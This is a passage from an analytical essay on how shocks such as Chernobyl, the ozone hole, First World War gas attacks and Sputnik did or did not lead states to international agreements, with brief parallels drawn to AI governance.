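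National security can also motivate restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries gave up the right to build nuclear weapons. The Soviet government badly wanted to keep West Germany from getting the bomb, the Americans feared that a war between smaller nuclear powers could draw them in, and neither had to give up any warheads. Sears counts non-proliferation among the successes, but the superpowers' own interests explain it at least as well as any concern for humanity. Aschenbrenner uses the same case to argue that such regimes ultimately rest on American military power.

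Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, goes further and argues that efforts to protect humanity will succeed only if states come to see them as part of their own national security. A nuclear war that ended civilisation would end the states as well. This suggests a change to Sears's theory, which ties what leaders want to protect to what they fear. Leaders who want to protect the same thing can fear different threats. Truman wanted to protect the United States and feared the Soviet Union, so he built the bomb. The presidents who negotiated the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty also wanted to protect the United States, but they feared fallout, accidental war and the spread of the weapon as well. After a shock, what leaders say they fear may therefore be a better guide to whether they will race than whether they speak for the nation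 or for humanity.

Speaking for humanity has its own dangers. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask who gets to define humanity and decide what its safety requires, given that people have often used the word to exclude those they called savages. They also doubt that anyone can separate the language of security from the emergency powers and hostility to outsiders that have long accompanied it. Unlike an enemy's attack, the risk of a future catastrophe may never end, so emergency measures against it could become permanent. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they think leads to surveillance of the entire planet.

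People who hold this view worry most that a powerful state could present its own interests as everyone's. Soviet leaders had reason to see the Baruch Plan that way. The United States offered it as a way to save the world from the atomic bomb, but would have remained the only country with the bomb until the controls were in place.

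## The view that preparation before the shock decides the outcome

When diplomats argued over the Baruch Plan in 1946, they had no international atomic agency to work through and no earlier agreement to build on. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, governments agreed on two treaties within five months. By then they had an agency with its own engineers and lawyers, and it had already published guidelines on most of what the treaties covered.

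Some people who study warning shots conclude from such cases that preparation matters more than how frightening the shock is. A shock opens what Kingdon called a policy window, and before it closes governments have time only for what is already within reach. One version of this view names five conditions that make an international agreement more likely, none of which concerns the number of deaths: an existing institution has technical expertise and can bring rivals together; investigators can show clearly what caused the harm; the harm crosses borders, so that several governments have a stake in preventing a repeat; those governments' political interests align; and a workable solution is available.

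### Three nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure and operators' mistakes caused part of a reactor core to melt at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Very little radioactivity escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry, and the federal regulator tightened its rules on training and emergency planning. In December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American plants and compares their performance. Foreign governments read the American reports and reviewed their own plants, but they signed no treaty. The accident had harmed nobody abroad, and the United States could correct the failings by itself.

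It did start some slower work. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear power and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons, to prepare a treaty on accidents. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), officials expected this to take too long, so they settled for advisory guidelines that negotiators might use later. The IAEA published guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984. Its *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) covered radioactive releases that cross borders.

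Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread fallout across much of Europe. Two days later, workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after Sweden demanded an explanation. On 5 May the G7 leaders called for a convention that would oblige countries to report nuclear accidents, and proposed "moving forward from the relevant IAEA guidelines" (Reagan Library, 1986). The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, soon wrote to Hans Blix, director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), suggesting one or more conventions on notification and assistance, and a larger role and budget for the agency (*Letter from Mr. M. Gorbachev*, 1986).

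The agency's staff gave the negotiators working drafts based on the guidelines. Watanabe, in *Multilateral conventions*, reports that experts from 62 countries finished both texts within five weeks. Governments adopted them on 26 September. One convention requires a country to warn others of an accident that could affect them, and the other sets out how countries can ask for and give help. Since the Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, nobody had to argue about who should host the talks. By the middle of May, both sides in the Cold War wanted a treaty, so they might well have reached one without the guidelines, but probably not by September.

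The conventions were also quick to negotiate because they required little of governments. Norbert Pelzer, a nuclear lawyer who contributed to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume, points out that the duty to notify covers only releases that could matter for the safety of another state, and that the country where the accident happens decides whether they do. After Chernobyl, the Soviet government denied that the release endangered other countries. Pelzer thinks it would probably have kept silent even if the convention had already been in force. Under the assistance convention, a country can ask for help and others can refuse, as they could without a treaty. It took governments until 1994 to agree on a convention for the safety of nuclear power stations.

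In March 2011, a tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japan rated the accident at seven, the top of the international severity scale, which only Chernobyl had reached before. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, proposed that international teams check the safety of one in ten of the world's reactors over three years. The action plan that governments approved in September left such visits voluntary. Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment to the 1994 convention that would have required new plants to be designed to prevent long-term contamination outside the site, and older plants to come as close to that as practicable. The United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 governments settled for a non-binding declaration with much the same aims.

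### Which conditions differed

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | IAEA | IAEA | IAEA |
| Cause of the harm | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| Harm across borders | None | Serious, in much of Europe | Slight |
| Political alignment | Little demand for a treaty | Both blocs wanted a treaty | Governments split over binding rules |
| Available solution | No agreed text | Guidelines and working drafts | Proposals for inspections and stricter designs |
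| International result | Voluntary guidelines and reviews | Two conventions | Non-binding plan |

The IAEA existed at the time of all three accidents, and everyone soon knew which plant had failed. These two conditions may still be necessary, but they cannot explain why only Chernobyl led to treaties. Harm across borders fits the pattern best, but it is not enough by itself, because Castle Bravo's fallout also crossed borders and the test ban still took nine years.

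It is harder to judge how much having a solution ready matters. Drafts were ready in 1986 but not in 1979, which supports the view. However, Chernobyl also did far more damage abroad than the 1979 accident, and two accidents cannot show which difference mattered more. After Fukushima, governments had specific proposals and rejected them, but they also had less need of a new treaty because the Chernobyl conventions already covered warning and assistance. Earlier agreements can therefore be part of the reason a later shock seems to achieve little.

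Protecting the nuclear industry gave governments that relied on it a further reason to agree in 1986. Japan chaired the G7 summit, and The Japan Times (2017) reported from declassified records that references to "radiation" and "concerns" about the accident disappeared from the draft statement. The final version called nuclear power "an energy source that will be ever more widely used in the future". Rules on warning neighbours could reassure the public at almost no cost to power companies. The Swiss amendment might have required expensive work on existing reactors, so protecting the industry was also a reason to oppose it.

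### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but for about ten years the chemical industry fought off wider limits. DuPont, the largest producer, argued that the science was too uncertain to justify them.

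In May 1985 British scientists reported that a large hole opened in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring. Two months earlier, governments convened by the United Nations Environment Programme had signed a framework treaty, the Vienna Convention. It set no limits on CFCs but gave its members a way to add limits later.

DuPont changed its position in 1986 and supported international limits on CFCs, which removed the most powerful American opponent of a treaty. It did not yet have substitutes on the market for most uses, but it said it could supply them in about five years if regulation created the demand. Limits would let the company sell a more expensive product, and an international agreement would also bind its foreign competitors. The Reagan administration generally disliked regulation but pressed for a strong agreement on ozone, partly because the scientific evidence had convinced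 the secretary of state, George Shultz.

In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Members also had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the agreement, so countries that stayed out would lose customers. The agreement let members tighten the limits as evidence came in. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC use altogether and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. Every country has since joined, and they have phased out about 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

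This case is the best evidence for preparation, because the institution, the framework treaty and the prospect of substitutes were all in place within about a year of the discovery. It is weaker evidence that agreement needs a clear cause. Governments signed the protocol on the basis of a strong theory and an alarming observation that they could not yet firmly connect. Scientists were still arguing over what had caused the Antarctic hole, and the aircraft measurements that pointed to chlorine came out some weeks later.

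### Reactors, refrigerants and weapons

None of these agreements required a government to give up a military advantage. Better refrigerants would not help a country win a war, and a safer Soviet reactor did not threaten the United States. If Sears is right that great powers usually fear each other more than they fear the technology, cases that gave them no military reason to fear each other cannot show that preparation would overcome that fear.

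The Chernobyl negotiations offer some direct evidence for this objection. The notification convention requires countries to report accidents at reactors, including military ones, but lets them decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. Berthold Moser, a lawyer writing in the same OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume, says this gap exists because nuclear-armed states refused to accept international rules for their weapons. India's representative complained about the gap at the signing. The negotiators had the same agency, guidelines and fresh memory of the accident for both subjects, but made only the reporting of reactor accidents compulsory. AI is harder to divide in this way, because the same model can be a commercial product and a source of military power.

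Still, Chernobyl did lead to cooperation between the Cold War rivals, even though relations were tense. In a statement on 14 May 1986, the White House said that Gorbachev's proposals on reactor safety deserved "the most serious consideration", but objected to his "unfounded charges" against the United States. Nineteen months later the two governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. If a civil accident helped to bring that about, the objection is much weaker.

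### Chernobyl and Soviet arms control

An analysis in The Washington Post argues that the Chernobyl accident contributed to the INF Treaty by strengthening Gorbachev's commitment to arms control. On this account, when he learned how badly the reactor had been designed, he came to distrust the Soviet military-industrial complex, including its claim that it could keep up an arms race with the United States.

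However, Gorbachev had begun pursuing disarmament before the Chernobyl accident. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* describes how, by the summer of 1985, Soviet officers had drafted a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons, which Gorbachev announced in January 1986. The Soviet Union had also stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985. Three weeks after Chernobyl, Gorbachev extended the halt, called the accident an "ominous warning" and invited the United States to join it. A Western diplomat quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet extends test ban. Cites Chernobyl as ominous warning* described this as "a rather naked attempt to take propaganda advantage". The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

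Historians disagree about how much the Chernobyl accident added. Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, writes that it "forced his hand", and thinks Gorbachev decided straight afterwards to seek a breakthrough in arms control. The mobilisation of troops and the resettlement of whole districts reminded senior officials of the Second World War, and Gorbachev used the disaster to attack the heroic image of Soviet nuclear power. That September, at talks on conventional forces in Stockholm, Soviet negotiators accepted inspections on their own territory for the first time, which later made it easier to verify the INF Treaty. But Zubok considers Gorbachev's domestic reforms at least as important as the fear of nuclear disaster, because he could not pay for them while matching every American weapon.

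Savranskaya and Blanton do not mention Chernobyl in their account of how the treaty came about. They begin with Soviet military studies from 1968 and 1972. War plans assumed that troops would advance 150 kilometres a day through central Europe, but the studies found that on a nuclear battlefield they could not advance even 50, and most would die of radiation poisoning. Savranskaya and Blanton also stress Gorbachev's meetings with Reagan and his decision in February 1987 to stop tying an agreement on medium-range missiles to limits on American missile defence in space.

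Chernobyl therefore probably made Gorbachev more impatient and weakened the opponents of inspection, but he had already chosen his course. The accident is poor evidence that a civil disaster can turn a government away from an arms race it wants to continue.

The treaty's history also supports the preparation view, because both governments had proposals ready when the politics changed, mainly as a result of a new Soviet leader. The officers who wrote the abolition plan held it back for about half a year, until Gorbachev's first summit with Reagan in November 1985 created a good opportunity to present it. The final treaty was close to Reagan's 1981 offer to scrap medium-range missiles, which few people on either side had expected the Soviet Union to accept when he made it.

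### Few cases and overlapping conditions

The five conditions come from a handful of well-documented cases often cited in debates about AI: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone layer and the Covid-19 pandemic. It is therefore no surprise that they fit those cases. A fair test would apply them to other shocks, including some where every condition held and governments still failed to agree. Countries have also made treaties, such as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, without any disaster.

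The conditions are also hard to separate. The institution produced the solution when the IAEA wrote the guidelines, and the solution helped produce the political alignment when the prospect of substitutes changed what DuPont wanted. Alignment is also nearly the same as the result, because governments whose interests agree will usually reach an agreement. It is a useful explanation only if the evidence for it predates the negotiations, as DuPont's 1986 statement does.

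A list of conditions for treaties also leaves out what else a government may have ready when a shock comes. When the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, Edward Teller and other American physicists had been working on the idea of a hydrogen bomb for seven years. Fermi and Rabi wrote their proposal for a pledge against the hydrogen bomb only after the Soviet test.

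## Does horror at a weapon stop states from building it? Chemical weapons after the First World War

In 1899, before any army had used gas on a large scale, most of the great powers promised at a peace conference in The Hague not to fire shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops released chlorine from cylinders instead of shells and let the wind carry it into the Allied trenches. This broke the spirit of the promise, though arguably not its wording. In early May the Allies decided to retaliate with gas.

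After the war, governments signed a new ban in 1925, this time with much stronger public support. Many of them also kept studying gas, and some later made more of it than all the armies of the First World War had used.

### Gas and masks, 1915 to 1918

SIPRI (1971) collected estimates that the armies released about 113,000 tons of chemical agents during the war, causing about 1.3 million casualties and at least 91,000 deaths. More than half of the dead were Russian. The figures are very rough, and most come from an officer of the US Chemical Warfare Service. By the same estimates, high explosives and small arms each caused about ten million casualties, so gas accounted for only about 6 percent of the total.

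The British records are better. They cover men who reached medical units in France and leave out those who died in the field.

| Year | Gas used by all armies (tons) | British gas casualties in France | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1915 | 3,600 | 12,792 | 2.4% |
| 1916 | 15,000 | 6,698 | 17% |
| 1917 | 35,000 | 52,452 | 3.4% |
| 1918 | 59,000 | 113,764 | 2.4% |

The death rate peaked in 1916 because Germany had begun mixing chlorine with phosgene, which is more poisonous. About a quarter of the British casualties from those attacks died. Both sides improved their masks, and the attackers responded with denser clouds, often released at night to catch men before they could put their masks on. In July 1917 Germany introduced mustard gas, which burns the skin and eyes, so a mask alone was no longer enough. It killed few of its victims but disabled nearly four times as many men per ton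 as the gases that attack the lungs.

By July 1918, half the shells in a typical German divisional ammunition dump contained gas. British and American commanders wanted gas in 20 to 30 percent of their artillery ammunition, and more in 1919. This was an arms race. Gas decided some local battles, but it did not win the war for either side.

### From Versailles to Geneva

In the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, the victors forbade Germany to make, own or import chemical weapons but accepted no such limit themselves. When the League of Nations asked its military advisers about gas in 1920, they answered that gas was no crueller than other weapons if used only against soldiers. They also thought that limits on peacetime production would not prevent its use in war.

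Experts at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22 reached a similar conclusion and proposed to protect only cities and other large groups of civilians. The American delegation overruled them. In a survey of American opinion, 366,975 people had favoured abolishing chemical warfare and 19 had favoured the experts' limited rule. The five naval powers signed a treaty that banned the use of gas altogether, and seven weeks later the US Senate approved it by 72 votes to none. But the treaty also restricted submarines, and France refused to ratify it because of those clauses, so the ban on gas never took effect.

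The next attempt began at a League conference on arms sales in Geneva in May 1925, where the United States suggested a ban on exporting poison gas. Zanders, in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, describes how this became a ban on use. Countries without a large chemical industry objected that they would be unable to buy gas while their neighbours could still make it. The delegates also could not decide which chemicals to stop at the border. Factories used phosgene to make dyes, and chlorine had many peaceful uses. The delegates had no way to tell whether a shipment was meant for a dye works or an arsenal.

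This is the dual-use problem, and it largely explains the form of the agreement. Because the delegates could not define the weapon by its ingredients, they banned its use. They took most of the wording from the failed Washington treaty and signed the Geneva Protocol on 17 June 1925. Later League committees found a better solution by defining a chemical weapon by its purpose, so that the same substance is lawful in a factory and unlawful in a shell. Zanders notes that later treaties banning possession rely on this definition.

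### A ban on using gas first

The Protocol bans the use of gas and germ weapons in war but not research, production or stockpiling, and it provides for no inspectors or penalties. It binds its members only "as between themselves", so it did not protect countries that had not joined, colonies or rebels.

Several governments, including those of France, Britain and the Soviet Union, narrowed the Protocol further when they ratified it, declaring that it would no longer bind them towards any enemy that used gas first or whose allies did. With these reservations the Protocol became, in effect, a promise not to use gas first. A government that reserved the right to retaliate had a reason to keep chemical weapons, so the ban was compatible with stockpiles and even gave governments a respectable argument for them.

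SIPRI thinks that a separate agreement to give up the weapons might have been possible in the late 1920s, when no army was firmly committed to gas and the national proposals were much alike. Governments instead tied the question to a general disarmament conference, and both efforts failed. SIPRI also suggests that public fear may have made agreement harder, because people greatly overestimated what gas could do and governments therefore insisted on very strict controls. SIPRI is judging with hindsight, and inspectors would have faced the same dual-use problem that the delegates in Geneva could not solve.

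### Amos Fries and the uses of horror

The US Army had created its Chemical Warfare Service in the summer of 1918. The service employed about 20,000 people at the armistice but was down to 800 men within six months, and the War Department wanted to abolish it as a separate branch. Brigadier General Amos Fries, who had helped build it, appealed directly to Congress. He hired publicists and won the support of veterans' groups and the American Chemical Society. In June 1920 Congress made the service permanent.

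Much of the campaign tried to frighten people. The service announced that three drops of a new liquid called lewisite would kill anyone whose skin they touched. A popular writer repeated an expert's claim that a dozen large lewisite bombs might have wiped out the population of Berlin. But the army had put lewisite into production without a field trial, and it turned out to be about as potent as mustard gas. American and British dye manufacturers joined the campaign because they wanted protection from German competitors. They argued that a country without dye factories would have no gas in the next war.

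Fries expected frightened citizens to pay for a strong gas service, but many decided that gas should be outlawed. In their report at the Washington conference, the American advisers used the same stories about poisoned cities to argue for a complete ban. SIPRI says that the world owes the publicists behind these stories "a debt of gratitude" for the Geneva Protocol. Fear of gas by itself favoured neither policy, since people could respond by arming or by banning the weapon.

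Supporters of the ban prevailed in Washington for a time. In June 1922 the War Department ordered the service to do only defensive work, and the service's budget fell from $1.35 million to $600,000. Fries's supporters then relied more on the argument that gas was humane because so few of its victims died. The American Chemical Society declared that a ban would mean giving up humane methods for "the old horrors of battle".

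They used this argument to stop the Geneva Protocol in the Senate. Its wording on gas was almost identical to the treaty the senators had approved unanimously in 1922. But this time 18 months passed between the signing and the debate, which gave Fries, the chemists and the veterans time to organise. The State Department had also neglected to involve senators in the negotiations or consult the War Department. James Wadsworth, who chaired the Senate's military affairs committee, cited a survey of doctors to argue that gas caused less suffering than other weapons, and said that no country facing defeat would give up a weapon that might save it. In December 1926 the government saw that it would lose and withdrew the Protocol without a vote. The United States did not ratify it until 1975.

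The two Senate debates come close to a controlled comparison. The weapon, the country and the wording were nearly the same, and the second debate was only four years further from the war. The main differences were the delay and the organised opposition, which fits Kingdon's idea that a policy window closes quickly.

Fries saved the service, but he did not start an arms race. The service's budget stayed between about $1.2 million and $1.5 million for most of the next decade. In 1934 American planners authorised the use of gas from the first day of a war, unless a treaty forbade it, but Congress and the army did not pay for the weapons. When the United States entered the Second World War, it had about 500 tons of chemical agents.

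### Tomka and the nerve agents

Germany could not legally own poison gas, so its army tested it in the Soviet Union. From 1928, about thirty Germans and a larger Soviet staff worked at a secret site code-named Tomka, near Volsk. They studied how mustard gas behaved in extreme heat and cold, built experimental weapons and tried out protective clothing. Participants risked execution if they talked about the project to outsiders. The work continued until the Germans left in 1933.

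The Soviet Union joined the Geneva Protocol in 1928 and Germany in 1929, while the trials were going on. Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles, but neither country was breaking the Protocol, which allowed research. German generals showed little enthusiasm for gas. In 1931 army planners considered advising that it was not worth acquiring. The programme grew rapidly only after 1934, as part of Hitler's general rearmament.

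The most important discovery of the period came from civilian chemistry. In 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist looking for better insecticides at IG Farben, made a compound so poisonous that tiny amounts sickened him. It was tabun, the first nerve agent. Nerve agents stop the body from controlling its muscles and breathing. A second, sarin, followed in 1938. The army learned of tabun because a 1935 decree required German laboratories to send it samples of highly toxic substances, and it began large-scale production in 1942. The delegates in Geneva in 1925 had struggled to separate military chemicals from existing civilian ones, and they could not have listed tabun because it had not yet been discovered.

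By 1937 German officers wrongly believed they were at least fifteen years behind their enemies in chemical warfare. When war broke out in 1939, Germany had about 12,000 tons of chemical agents, while Britain had about 500 tons of mustard gas and little else. Without verification, the ban left states ignorant of what their rivals had. Germany's mistake encouraged it to stockpile chemical weapons, but also made its leaders less willing to start a gas war.

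### Biological programmes and mutual suspicion

The Protocol covers germs because Poland insisted on it. In a longer history summarised in The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), Zanders traces Poland's insistence partly to press rumours that the Soviet Union had begun an offensive germ programme. Poland had recently lost hundreds of thousands of people to epidemics and had a long border with the Soviet Union, which was not at the conference. Scientists consulted by the League had doubted that most germs would survive being fired in a shell, and had pointed out that an epidemic could spread to the attacker's own side.

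France had already begun research on germ weapons in the early 1920s, mainly out of fear of Germany, so the Protocol cannot have been the original cause. The Soviet Union was working on them by the late 1920s. Britain became alarmed in 1934, when the journalist Henry Wickham Steed claimed that German agents had secretly tested how bacteria spread in the Paris and London underground railways. The British government set up a committee on germ weapons in 1936 and began serious experiments around 1940. Yet according to SIPRI, Germany had no concerted experimental programme until 1943, so France and Britain were preparing for an attack that Germany could not have carried out.

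The ban contributed to this in a limited way, because it showed every general staff that other governments took germ weapons seriously but gave none of them a means of checking rumours. It also still permitted research, and defensive research can look very much like preparation for an attack. This is a security dilemma in which rivals have no visible fleet or fortress to assess. To design a vaccine or a mask, scientists need to know what an enemy might use, so they have to grow the germ or make the gas. In 1936 the British War Office told Parliament that it had to study possible ways of using gas in order to train soldiers to survive it.

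### Did the ban persuade Ishii?

A stronger claim is that the Protocol inspired the worst biological weapons programme of the century. Ishii Shiro, a Japanese army doctor, is said to have reasoned that germ weapons must work, or diplomats would not have bothered to outlaw them. He later led the organisation that became known as Unit 731, which killed thousands of prisoners in experiments in occupied Manchuria.

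SIPRI supports a weaker version of the story, that European attention to the subject at Geneva was apparently one reason for Japan's interest. The dates also fit, because Ishii was pressing the army to study germ weapons by the late 1920s. However, much of the evidence about his motives comes from what Japanese officers told American investigators after 1945, when they had a strong motive to present the programme as a response to others. Ishii's claims of Soviet germ sabotage in Manchuria served the same purpose.

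Even if Ishii did make the argument, it explains very little of Japan's programme. Military doctors in many countries could read the Protocol, but only Japan, which had signed it but not ratified it, had a germ warfare staff of 3,000 by 1940. The ban probably helped Ishii ask for money, but Japan's conquest of Manchuria in 1931 gave him a remote place to work and a supply of prisoners, and he had powerful supporters in the army. According to SIPRI, he kept the programme secret from the emperor's close advisers as well as from other countries, which suggests that he expected disapproval at home.

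Japanese forces also used the results. Chinese health officials reported that plague killed 99 people in the port of Ningbo in 1940, after Japanese aircraft dropped grain over it. In 1971 SIPRI still treated such reports as allegations. In 2002 a Tokyo court accepted that Japanese units had spread disease in China, but it refused the victims compensation.

### Gas in Ethiopia and China

Italy had ratified the Protocol without reservations in 1928. In December 1935, during its invasion of Ethiopia, its aircraft began dropping gas bombs on Ethiopian troops, and later released mustard gas as a fine spray. Italian commanders used gas to protect their advancing columns from ambush and to turn Ethiopian retreats into routs. Chemical weapons caused 15,000 of about 50,000 Ethiopian army casualties, according to a Soviet estimate. Italy first denied the attacks, then argued at the League that the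 Protocol allowed gas as a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities. Other governments protested but did not stop the attacks.

Japan used gas in China from 1937. The Chinese government counted 889 incidents before 1939, and an American officer investigated an attack at Yichang in 1941 that reportedly killed 600 soldiers. Most Chinese troops, like the Ethiopians, had no masks or protective clothing and little prospect of retaliating with gas.

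In the Spanish Civil War, by contrast, neither side seems to have used gas on any significant scale. SIPRI suggests that both were seeking foreign support, which a scandal would have endangered. Public revulsion seems to have offered more protection where foreign governments and newspapers were watching closely and could affect the outcome.

### Why Europe's armies did not use gas again

Almost everyone in Europe expected gas in the next war. By the end of September 1938 the British government had issued thirty million masks to civilians. Yet no army used gas on a European battlefield between 1939 and 1945, apart from a few isolated and disputed incidents.

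The usual explanation is deterrence. In May 1942 Churchill warned that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, Britain would drop gas on military targets across Germany. General Hermann Ochsner, who commanded Germany's chemical troops, later wrote that the country could not have answered such attacks because it was losing control of the air. Late in the war, when Hitler hinted at using nerve gas against the advancing Soviet army, none of his generals spoke up in support. The Allies had not discovered nerve gas, but German experts suspected they had. The attacks on Ethiopia and China also fit, since neither country could retaliate with gas.

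But deterrence does not explain why most armies had so little gas to begin with. SIPRI emphasises that these armies were not ready to use it. Gas depended on the weather and took up a lot of transport. It would also have slowed the fast attacks that Germany relied on in 1939 and 1940. Gas would have been useful in some situations, such as defending a beach against a landing, and armies that valued it would have prepared for them. Most senior officers disliked it. They studied it because they thought the enemy might use it, and fear of retaliation then restrained commanders who already had little wish to use it.

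In *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro traces that dislike to the habits of military organisations. He compares gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities. Governments had tried to limit all three between the wars, and all three invited retaliation, but only the restraint on gas lasted. The German navy had trained its submarines to sink merchant ships and the British air force had built itself around bombing, while no major army had organised itself around gas. This comparison is a serious problem for the view that deterrence alone explains the restraint on gas, because fear of retaliation did not prevent the bombing of cities.

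Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that gas carried a stigma that deadlier weapons did not because diplomats had singled it out as illegitimate since 1899, before it existed as a modern weapon, and each later ban made it look more exceptional. The taboo applied most strongly between countries that regarded one another as civilised, which helps to explain why Italy felt freer to use gas in Africa than in Europe. Price's account also implies that officers' lack of preparation for gas warfare was itself an effect of the taboo, if they neglected gas partly because the public hated it and a treaty condemned it.

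American plans for the invasion of Japan in 1945 help separate these explanations. Japan could no longer threaten American cities with gas, and neither country had ratified the Protocol. A US chemical warfare committee had calculated that unrestricted gas attacks would force Japan to surrender within three months. Yet the military chiefs never asked President Truman for permission to use gas. They had 248,000 gas bombs in the Pacific and would have needed more than 1.1 million for the first month. They also overestimated what Japan could do to American landing forces and to civilians in China. Admiral Leahy, the president's chief of staff, opposed using gas outright, and in 1943 President Roosevelt had publicly promised that the United States would not use it first.

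Shortages and some fear of retaliation therefore still mattered. But the objection was to gas in particular, not to killing civilians in general, since the United States burned much of Tokyo in March 1945 and dropped two atomic bombs that August. Revulsion and the Protocol seem to have had most of their effect before the war, by keeping gas marginal in the armed forces, while deterrence discouraged leaders from changing their minds once the fighting had begun.

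None of this stopped states from stockpiling the weapons once war came. SIPRI estimates that the United States made about 135,000 tons of chemical agents by 1945, Germany 70,000, Britain 35,000 and Japan 7,500. That total is more than twice what all the armies released in the First World War. After 1945 the victors studied the captured nerve agents, and the United States and the Soviet Union built large stocks. Governments did not agree to give up chemical weapons entirely until the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, 78 years after Ypres.

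## Does it matter whether the shock is a rival's success? Sputnik

Soldiers on both sides had suffered from gas, so every government knew what a ban would prevent. By contrast, when the Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit on 4 October 1957, only its rivals had reason to be alarmed. The satellite was an aluminium ball 22 inches across, with two radio transmitters that failed after about three weeks. But a rocket powerful enough to launch it could probably also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and nobody had a defence against such a missile.

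On 26 August, the Soviet Union had announced a successful ICBM test of the same type of rocket that would launch Sputnik, and few Americans had taken much notice. The Soviet ability to strike American cities hardly changed in the next six weeks. After Sputnik, though, anyone with a suitable short-wave receiver could hear a Soviet machine passing overhead.

### What Eisenhower thought and what he could say

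The alarm took several days to build. NASA's *From Sputnik I to TV-3* quotes a Newsweek correspondent who found "massive indifference" in Boston the day after the launch, and another who reported that people in Denver were talking more about football and flu than about the satellite. Politicians helped change the mood. Senator Richard Russell declared that the Russians had "the ultimate weapon". According to NASA, Lyndon Johnson, the Senate Democratic leader, began planning an inquiry on the night of the launch and saw an issue that could help his career and his party.

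President Eisenhower tried to calm people down. At a press conference on 9 October, he said that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", although he admitted that it proved the Soviet Union had a very powerful rocket (The American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference*, 1957). In private, he worried about the rocket. *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, by Ryan and Keeley, quotes his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, who recalled that Soviet missiles had been on Eisenhower's mind for three or four years.

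The satellite itself was partly good news for Eisenhower. The United States hoped to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit and wanted other countries to accept that satellites could fly over anyone's territory. At a meeting on 10 October, recorded by the National Security Council (1957), the deputy defence secretary, Donald Quarles, said the Soviets had been very helpful, because Sputnik had crossed practically every country and nobody had protested. Eisenhower could not tell the public this without revealing the plan. When a reporter asked him about surveillance from space, he said it was a long way off, though he had asked Quarles about a reconnaissance satellite the day before.

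At the same meeting Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, warned against letting American scientists race to do everything before the Russians did. Another official wondered whether the country should aim for the Moon. Eisenhower preferred to keep the existing satellite programme, though he had already asked for an army rocket to be made ready as well. He seems to have underestimated the political damage. A week later, the United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) concluded that American prestige had suffered a severe blow and that allies were worried about the military balance.

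### Sputnik 2, Vanguard and the Gaither Report

On 3 November the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 2, which carried about half a ton of equipment and a dog named Laika. Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* reports that the outcry in the American press had convinced the Soviets to go ahead with it. If so, the American reaction to the first launch helped cause the second. On 6 December an American rocket, Vanguard, rose about four feet, fell back and exploded, and newspapers called it "Flopnik".

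Between those two events Eisenhower received the Gaither Report, a secret study of how the country could survive a nuclear attack. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that the National Security Council authorised the study in April, six months before Sputnik. Its original subject was civil defence, but the panel also warned that a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on the ground. It recommended spending about $44 billion over five years on missiles, defences and fallout shelters. The annual defence budget was then about $45 billion.

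The council heard the report on 7 November. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), Eisenhower said the country must not panic or become complacent. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, objected that a shelter programme for Americans alone would cost the United States its European allies. Eisenhower never adopted the programme. The Washington Post published the report's main conclusions on 20 December.

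### The missile gap

In late 1957 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it rushed. The United States expected to have 65 in 1961. In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the figure of 500 to an earlier mistake. Air Force analysts had expected the Soviet Union to build about 500 long-range bombers because they thought it would need that many to attack the United States. CIA economists then worked out from the tail numbers of Soviet bombers that the factory was making them in batches of five, not ten. After Sputnik, the Air Force accepted that the bombers were not coming and predicted 500 missiles instead.

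The next major estimate, approved in February 1960, was lower but still far too high. The table compares its forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers with the numbers analysts later established.

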